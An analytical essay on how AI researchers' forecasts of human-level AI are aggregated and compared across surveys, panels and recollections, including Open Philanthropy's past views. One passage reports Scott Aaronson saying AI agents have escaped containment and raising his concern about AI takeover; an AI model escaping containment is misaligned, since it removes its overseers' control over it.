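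The reply shows that some pooling is unavoidable, but it doesn't fully justify this case. Asking for years and asking for probabilities are two ways to get the same forecast, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Adamczewski also chose to give each milestone half the weight, which meant resampling the FAOL answers because more people had answered about HLMI. Counting every respondent once would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and produced an earlier date. A single pooled date is a fair summary for a reader who will remember only one number, but anyone describing what researchers believed in 2023 should also give the separate dates.

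### How far apart the individual answers are

The raw answers show how much people disagreed when they all answered the same question in the same form. Adamczewski reports the 15th and 85th percentiles, which mark off the middle 70% of answers:

| 2023 question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
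| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Among people asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, about 15% said 2030 or earlier and about 15% said 2073 or later. They all answered the same question, so the difference can't come from the wording. Some of it may still come from people interpreting the definition differently or guessing.

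When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL that people's fitted curves gave for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A combined forecast of around 50% for those years is therefore one that few respondents gave. The HLMI answers were widely spread but didn't divide so sharply.

Readers can easily miss this spread because the survey's published charts show a narrow band around the combined curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band in 2023 came from the larger sample and doesn't mean that respondents' forecasts had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

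Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, although the forecasts varied a lot.

The date 2047 is the year by which the experts' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. It doesn't mean that a typical expert expected HLMI in that year or that half of the experts expected it by then, and it isn't evidence of a consensus. In the example with three experts, the mean curve reaches 50% after about 33 years. At that point the first expert gives human-level AI a 98% chance of having arrived, the second gives 44% and the third gives 8%, so only one of the three thinks it more likely than not.

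### Why one survey has several dates

Different authors give different dates for a 50% chance of HLMI from the same survey. The 2016 paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averaged the individual curves and got 45 years, or 2061, but gives 2057 when comparing its results with another survey. According to AI Impacts' page on the 2016 survey, 2057 is the median answer from people who were given fixed probabilities, calculated without using curves.

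The date of 2058 comes from Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers again in 2019 and reanalysed the 2016 data to make the results comparable. They fitted the same gamma curves but took the median *k* and the median θ separately, and drew one curve from those two numbers. The median *k* may come from one person and the median θ from another, so the resulting curve may not match anyone's forecast. They had planned to average the probabilities, but switched to this method because of evidence that it is more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. For the 2019 survey they reported the results of both methods. The 50% dates were close, although the new method gave a steeper curve.

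Zhang and colleagues also give 2062 for the 2016 survey, but this figure covers only the 49 people whose answers they could match between the two surveys.

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a wait of 37 years from the 2022 survey, which gives 2059, and called it "a complicated aggregate forecast". Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2023 results that the date became 2060 after small changes to the code and better data cleaning.

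| Survey | Date for HLMI | Who reports it | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2057 | AI Impacts | Median answer, fixed probabilities only |
| 2016 | 2058 | Zhang and colleagues | Curve from the median *k* and median θ |
| 2016 | 2061 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Mean of all the curves |
| 2016 | 2062 | Zhang and colleagues | Only the 49 people matched with 2019 |
| 2022 | 2059 | Grace | Mean of all the curves, first calculation |
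| 2022 | 2060 | Grace and colleagues | The same method, after corrections |

The dates for FAOL vary too. The 2016 paper gives 122 years, or 2138, in its main text but rounds this to 120 years in its summary. The 2025 journal version of the 2023 results, also by Grace and colleagues, gives the 2016 date as 2136, which may come from the rounded figure.

These differences are tiny compared with the spread of individual answers, but they matter when comparing surveys. Comparing 2058 with 2060 would suggest that researchers' forecasts moved two years later between 2016 and 2022. With the same method for both surveys, the date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

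The same problem could arise with the next set of results. In October 2025, AI Impacts was still preparing the results of a fourth round, held in 2024. Adamczewski says AI Impacts plans to use his code for future rounds. If it also adopts his preferred settings, the new date should be compared with 2073, the date those settings give for the 2023 round, instead of 2047.

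## How to tell whether expert opinion has moved

Even if every survey round calculates its date in the same way, the date can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of respondents expect human-level AI in 2065 and 40% expect it in 2035, so the median is 2065. If the next round reaches more of the second group, so that they make up 60% of respondents, the median becomes 2035 even though no one's forecast has changed.

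Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys about the arrival of human-level AI, the first from 1972. Most of the combined dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 most have fallen between 2040 and 2070. Much of this apparent shift towards later dates may come from differences in who was surveyed and how human-level AI was defined. Some of the earlier surveys relied heavily on people at AGI conferences, who tend to give early dates, whereas the larger surveys since 2016 went to authors at machine learning conferences.

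### Repeated samples and panels

A repeated survey can draw a new sample from the same population each time, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI does, while a panel survey questions the same people each time. If older sceptics retire and younger enthusiasts replace them, the field's opinion moves even though nobody has changed their mind. Repeated samples will show that change, but a panel will not.

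Repeated samples show only the net change. If 30% of researchers move their dates ten years earlier and another 30% move theirs ten years later, the combined date may hardly change, and only a panel can show how many people moved. But panels lose members, and those who stay may be the ones most interested in the subject. A panel also misses people who have joined the field since it began, and answering repeated surveys may make its members think harder about AI timelines than their colleagues do.

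### A date that stands still

Surveys often ask how many years away a milestone is, and the organisers add the answer to the current year to get a predicted date. If researchers always answered "45 years", the predicted date would move one year later every year, which is the pattern Bostrom described. If the predicted date stays the same from one survey to the next, researchers expect a shorter wait than they did before.

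| Round | HLMI, 50% chance | Wait | FAOL, 50% chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136–2138 | 120–122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37–38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, but the time remaining until that date fell by about seven years. A newspaper could truthfully report either that researchers' forecasts had barely changed or that human-level AI now seemed much closer.

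Someone who learns nothing except that human-level AI has not arrived yet should move their forecast later. Take a researcher who, at the start of 2027, gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, 50% by the end of 2050 and 90% by the end of 2110. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, that first 10% is ruled out. Half of the remaining 90% is 45%, so the new median is the year when the original forecast reached 55%. If the chance is spread evenly between 2050 and 2110, that year is 2058. Over six years, the median has moved about eight years later, although the researcher has learned nothing else about AI.

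A steady HLMI date from 2016 to 2022 suggests that progress slightly exceeded researchers' expectations. But the date for full automation of labour moved 26–28 years later over the same period. Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer rounds. These results conflict, so I wouldn't claim that opinion moved either way in those six years.

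### The 2019 survey and its small panel

Zhang and colleagues used both methods in 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2018 and combined forecasts of human-level AI from 289 of them, which gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2016 forecast, recalculated with the same method, gave a 50% chance by 2058, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The two dates refer to different milestones, though. Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast HLMI, which covers every task. The new respondents in 2019 forecast machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet, so the same forecasters should have given it an earlier date. Perhaps researchers had become more sceptical and the easier question hid the change, or perhaps they paid little attention to the exact definition.

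For the panel, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016 and asked them the original question. 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. Each of the 49 got the same form of the question as before, which matters because in the main 2019 sample people given fixed probabilities predicted waits 57% shorter than people given fixed years. The panel's date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

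The change in the panel's forecasts was also not statistically significant. Forecasts for events decades away are rough guesses, and the same person might give a different one on another day. Suppose 30 of the 49 people had moved later and 19 earlier. If each person were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. The panel is therefore weak evidence that researchers became more sceptical, but it can't show that their views stayed the same.

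Panel members were not typical of the 2016 respondents either. Only 14% of them had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Dropout can't explain why the remaining 49 changed their own answers, but those who left may have changed theirs differently.

Researchers did become more optimistic about some narrower milestones. The 2016 respondents had given AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and the new respondents in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may have caused the change. A researcher could reasonably be impressed by those advances without expecting machines able to do everything to arrive any sooner.

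### The drop between 2022 and 2023

The 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the clearest shift on record. AI Impacts notes that the surveys were fourteen months apart and had mostly identical questions. The organisers also calculated both dates the same way. But in 2023 they invited authors from six venues instead of two, so the new venues might have brought in more people who expected HLMI sooner.

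The four new venues can't account for much of the drop. In 2023, their date and the date from the original two conferences were about three months apart. The combined date must lie between the two, so adding the new venues moved it by about three months at most.

Changes in where respondents had studied can't explain it either. In 2023, graduates of Asian universities gave an HLMI date 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these graduates to including only them, the date would have moved by only about 11 years, and the sample's makeup changed less than that.

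Many established researchers probably revised their forecasts between 2022 and 2023, because newcomers with earlier dates are unlikely to explain the whole change. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates in the 2022 forecast implies about a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047, whereas the 2023 forecast gave 50%. If 30% of the 2023 respondents were new to the field and everyone else still gave 33%, the newcomers would have had to give an average of 90%, which is hard to believe.

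Chance is an unlikely explanation too. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who gave years for fixed probabilities and got a p-value of 0.0001, meaning a difference at least that large would appear about once in 10,000 comparisons if opinion hadn't changed. Non-response bias is harder to rule out, because people impressed by ChatGPT might have been keener to answer a survey about AI in 2023 than in 2022. But to explain the shift, that bias would have had to change a great deal in fourteen months.

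The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, compared with 13 years for the other forecast, but the expected wait shrank by a little over a third in both cases. The average date for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. Respondents may have become more confident about AI's general direction without expecting every task to become feasible sooner.

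### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, the best source on whether individual experts are changing their minds has been the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. They receive a survey on different subjects each month, so the panel doesn't produce a new AGI date every time.

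Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and did cover AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

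To find the date for a 50% chance without the assumption, we need the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, which are 15 years apart:

2050 + (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) × 15 = 2057.5

The unconditional date is therefore roughly 2057. This is approximate partly because it assumes a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The median answers of 80% and 2050 may also come from different people, and multiplying medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 30% and 70% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional chances for 2050 are 30%, 24% and 70%, with a median of 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this problem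 by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

We can't tell from the panel's date and the 2023 survey's date which way expert opinion moved, because the two were produced differently. Grace and colleagues' respondents had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The panel's date for a less demanding milestone was about ten years later, even after two and a half years of rapid progress, which could be mistaken for growing scepticism. But the panel included economists and policy researchers, and its date required most members to agree that AGI existed. The HLMI date came from averaging everyone's probabilities, which in 2023 gave an earlier date than taking the median. HLMI respondents also assumed that no disaster would interrupt science.

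### The people who answered twice

The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture is a 9. In both waves, 264 experts and superforecasters answered.

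The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 the first time and level 8 the second.

Both groups' averages rose, but 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these percentages refer to all 264 participants, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so the evidence for a shift comes mainly from the averages and the most likely levels. A survey that drew a new sample each time could not have shown that so many people moved in opposite directions.

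The question was about AI's impact, so the answers don't show how much anyone changed their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Someone can expect AGI in the same year as before but now think it will matter more.

### The dispute over the scenario question

In November 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to another question in the panel's first wave, which described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The question had no option for less progress, and the critic thought calling such advances "slow" would influence the answers.

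One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a reasonable defence of the options, but it doesn't rule out a framing effect. Respondents may treat the middle option as normal progress, whatever it describes.

A second, more serious objection was that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster might see a 51% chance of progress so fast that every panellist picks "rapid", and a 49% chance that none does. The average of the two possible vote shares is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, so the forecaster's answer will equal the probability only if they report the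 average.

The author at first defended the use of probabilities and agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" one. After further criticism, the blogger titotal convinced the Forecasting Research Institute that this was an error, and the institute changed its report and launch post. The revised result for the rapid scenario is that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose it. People often quote this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which may be close to what the experts meant, although they weren't asked for that probability.

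The Wave 8 question about AGI avoids this problem because panellists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But their answers still measure beliefs about a future vote, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should give the later date.

### Comparing the panel's forecasts with events

One of the panel's forecasts nearly came true while the survey was still open. The survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. When Wave 8 opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

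The experts' two forecasts were also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means the time would double about every seven months. At that rate it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, yet the median expert gave a 50% chance of 8 hours by 2030. Either experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they hadn't compared the two forecasts.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared forecasts by himself and others with what happened:

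| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

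A scorecard published before the deadline will make forecasters look too cautious. If revenue passes a December forecast in July, the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until December. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. He also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Still, the FrontierMath error is far too large to be explained by early scoring, and a test score of 94% leaves little room for later results to change the assessment.

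Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks ought to move their AGI dates earlier, but we can't assume that they did. Some may have decided that the benchmarks were easier than they looked, and kept the same date.

### Expert opinion in late 2026

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 for its fourth Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The following July, a forum user asked for something newer than the 2023 results (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the new results should be out soon. The results file that Todd cites appears to date from September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd gives the researchers' median estimate of when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which was about 2054, but no date for HLMI.

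In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody can still hold the typical view of the 2024 respondents on that question. The panel had been deeply divided about it in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

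Some experts have said publicly how much such results affected them. Twenty years ago, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and many of his colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved major mathematical problems. In September, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that both had now happened, and that he had accordingly changed how seriously he took the idea of AI taking over the world. He did not give a date for human-level AI.

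Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave dates, which moved in both directions within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, AI would go from automating all programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By July, with more data, their estimate had risen to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

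METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news story about the forecast, gives more detail. METR combined several test results into one score and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The public version of the report leaves out the evidence for an important claim, that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speedup.

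If progress is 1.9 times as fast and 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, as METR guessed, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Replacing 1.9 with METR's lowest alternative, 1.1, gives less than 1.1, and using its highest gives about 2.5. The forecasters also had other evidence, but a good deal of their revision depends on this uncertain estimate. The six forecasters share that evidence and much of their reasoning, so their revision is weaker evidence that expert opinion has moved than the same revision by six independent researchers would be.

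Nine days later, Defense One ran a headline saying experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) shows how far the news had spread beyond specialists. But experts could say AI might arrive that soon whether they put the chance at 5% or 60%. Public revisions are also a selected group, as public predictions are, because a researcher who has changed their mind has something to write about, while one who still expects human-level AI in 2060 probably doesn't.

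Larger groups also made their views public in 2026, but not about dates. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. It says the companies "believe they could be close" to automating that research. Signing is good evidence of concern, but the signers may have had different years in mind, and we don't know what those who didn't sign thought. In early November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. A researcher could hold that view with a median date of either 2028 or 2045.

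| Group | When they answered | What they expected | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, in Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | 38 months |
| AI authors, in Todd | December 2024 | No Millennium-type solution by AI until about 2054 | 2 years |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 7 months |
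| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Less than a month |

The HLMI date of 2047 comes from a survey answered before the end of 2023. It still circulates widely, and a reader could easily mistake it for a recent forecast because the paper behind it appeared in a journal in October 2025. The date had moved by 13 years in the fourteen months before the survey, so it could have moved a long way in the 38 months after it. There are newer opinions, but the most recent come from the smallest and most selected group.

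Most of the known changes of mind since the summer of 2026 have been towards earlier dates. I think AI researchers as a whole have probably moved in the same direction, but nobody has published evidence of how far. It would be wrong to say in December 2026 either that researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 or that they now expect it in 2027.

The expert panel could provide a much better answer. Its members gave their dates for AGI in the spring, shortly before the breakthroughs in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. If the Forecasting Research Institute asked them the same question again, it could see how many had changed their dates, in which direction and by how much.

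## Remembered beliefs, private beliefs and the beliefs of organisations

People who were present can describe what a group believed even if nobody surveyed it at the time. In December 2025, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out what he thought Open Philanthropy had believed about AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and invited people with better information to correct him (Yudkowsky, 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*). Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of research on AI risk.

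Yudkowsky thought the organisation had put the median date for AGI about 30 years away and the chance of "AI ruin" (roughly, AI destroying humanity) at 10% or less. He also thought these beliefs had controlled its grants. Many of the replies relied on memory, and some described things people had said only in private.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how well people remember their own forecasts in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the same students to recall their probabilities as accurately as they could, and to say which outcomes had happened.

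When the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. They also tended to remember giving lower probabilities to events they believed had not happened, though this effect was weaker. About two thirds of the students showed hindsight bias when asked within two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. We would expect about half if their memories had been poor but unbiased.

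Later studies found that the bias is common but usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and the probability people gave it. The effect was smaller for people who knew the subject well. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows an event happened gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know.

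A small error in remembering a probability can move a remembered date by years. Suppose that in 2020 a researcher gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, rising steadily to 50% by 2060. If the researcher now remembers each probability as ten percentage points higher than it was, the remembered median is 2054 instead of 2060.

The direction of the error in people's memories of their forecasts depends on when they are asked. In 2025, after several years of rapid progress, people would tend to remember expecting AI sooner than they actually had. Those asked after the disappointments of the 1970s would have tended to remember being more cautious than they were, which may be why Minsky's later account of his views in 1970 fits so badly with what he had published.

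A small example comes from the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's thread, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Yudkowsky complained that the title *AI 2027* staked its authors' credibility on a year. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that for a while he had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" instead. When someone asked what his top choice had been, he checked the survey his team had used to pick a name. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" had come third. He may well have argued for the latter at some point, but it was also the title that looked best in hindsight.

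### Private and public beliefs

Even someone who remembers perfectly what colleagues said may not know what they thought. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. People can misrepresent their beliefs for the same reason. If enough of them do, they may produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but think most of the others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found this at Princeton, where students were on average less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed other students were. A survey could look for pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers by asking them anonymously for their own timeline and the one they think a typical colleague would give.

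Researchers who expected AI early had several reasons to keep quiet before 2022. One commenter on LessWrong recalled a private talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality. They worried that if they spoke openly, others would join a race to build AI without also deciding that it was dangerous.

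Reputation was another reason. A second commenter had heard that when Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed academics about funding AI research, the academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff feared that associating with MIRI would damage their credibility. This is only a rumour, but the commenter also cited Open Philanthropy's report on a grant to MIRI. According to the report, Open Philanthropy had apparently considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest partly for the signal it would send.

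The podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* describes a case from after the period in dispute. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claims that from 2023 or early 2024, the reputational worries of Open Philanthropy's main funder sharply limited which grants the organisation could make. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided.

People who depend on a funder may also adopt its views, or pretend to. Yudkowsky suspects that Open Philanthropy's grantees knew what it wanted to hear. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), one of those grantees, recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion. The person declined to give one because they didn't want grantees to adjust their views to match. Open Philanthropy evidently saw the danger, but grantees could still guess its views from its published reports.

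Most of these pressures would have made public forecasts later than private ones. Hindsight bias would also make people remember their private forecasts as earlier than they were. If someone says in 2025 that "we all privately expected it sooner", we can't tell from the recollection alone whether they are revealing a belief they once had to hide or misremembering.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Yudkowsky's main evidence on timelines was a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, which gave a median date of about 2050. Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning software that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did, but Yudkowsky described her forecast as one of AGI. In a reply to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett pointed out that such a speed-up would mean growth of 20–30% a year. Barnett's own median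 for transformative AI is around 2045, so he doesn't think events have refuted the report.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She used six reference points, or "anchors", some taken from biology. The median requirement was about 10²⁸ operations for an anchor based on what a human brain does while growing up, and about 10⁴¹ for one based on all the animal brains in the course of evolution. She then assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, and estimated how fast computers would become cheaper and budgets would grow. To produce the forecast, she worked out when somebody could afford enough computation under each anchor, and weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

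The weights matter a great deal because the requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion. Kokotajlo recalled that at the time he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. The report is good evidence of Cotra's own judgments in 2020, but much weaker evidence of what colleagues who admired her method believed, because they could use it and still disagree with her by twenty years.

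Cotra also published a revised forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Its median was about 2040, which was only 18 years away.

Open Philanthropy also published forecasts by Tom Davidson. His *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* (2021) estimated only an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, based mostly on how long people had been attempting it. The former CHAI researcher remembered a later report by Davidson, on how quickly AI might take off, as implying much earlier dates than Cotra's. Someone who had helped to build that report's model replied that the basic version already existed in a spreadsheet in December 2021, so the report may not have been just a reaction to ChatGPT, which had come out two months before it.

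Yudkowsky cited a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, for the low estimate of risk. The report put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% in May 2022.

### What the replies added

The former CHAI researcher largely accepted Yudkowsky's summary. They wrote that if you had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole in about 2020, "~30 year median timelines" and "~10% utter AI ruin" would be reasonable, although this left out a lot of detail. They said they had some non-public knowledge of the matter. But they didn't think Open Philanthropy had been trying to promote those beliefs, or that the beliefs had much effect on its grants for technical research.

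Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy has funded, disagreed more strongly. He recalled that many Open Philanthropy staff expected AI in less than 30 years and put the risk above 10%. He also thought that most of the organisation's AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios in which AI arrived early and was dangerous, because staff believed they could make more difference there. As evidence, he cited Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and that without this belief AI risk would have been a lower priority.

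Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied too. He had since left, and according to LessWrong's biographical page *Holden Karnofsky*, he joined Anthropic in January 2025. For the numbers, he quoted a post that he considered the best public record of his views in November 2021, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He also recalled thinking much the same for several years before that. By December 2025, he put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%.

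Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EA", meaning people at Oxford in the effective altruism movement. The philosopher Toby Ord answered with a record from 2017, when he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year. Nobody saw anyone else's curve. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, then 17 years away, and only two of the dates were more than 30 years away.

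Ord's list is strong evidence against a claim about the institute as a whole, though he didn't explain how he chose the participants, and Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, was not among them. The list also lets us check the memory of William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, who had written the day before that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years. Ord's own curve gave 17, so MacAskill remembered it well after eight years, and his small error is in the direction you would expect from hindsight bias.

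### What "the organisation believed" can mean

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to believe something. On a summative account, a group believes a claim if most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert argues instead that a group believes what its members have jointly committed to accept as a body. On her account, a committee can believe as a compromise that a project will take five years, even if half its members privately think it will take three and the other half think seven.

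Shlegeris made a similar point in the thread. Open Philanthropy had many staff with different opinions, which changed over time, so he thought it made little sense to ask what the organisation believed. The question becomes easier if we say which of four things we mean:

| Meaning | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The average view of staff | Recollections by Shlegeris, MacAskill and the former CHAI researcher | They conflict, and none gives individual dates |
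| The leaders' view | Karnofsky's posts from 2021 and 2022 | A median of 2060, and a risk of at least 10% |
| The published report | Cotra (2020) and Carlsmith (2021) | A median of about 2050, and a risk of about 5%, later more than 10% |
| The assumption behind spending | Karnofsky's 2016 statement | AI within 20 years was likely enough to plan for |

We know least about the staff average. MacAskill's impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report, which supports Shlegeris. But nobody produced a list of staff forecasts like Ord's, so we can't say whether the average staff member in 2020 expected AI in 20 years or 30.

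Yudkowsky's claim about timelines holds up best for the leaders. Karnofsky's median of 2060 was almost 39 years away in November 2021 and later than Cotra's. This fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected longer waits. Karnofsky's statement about a 10% chance by 2036 is consistent with his median, because one forecast can include both figures.

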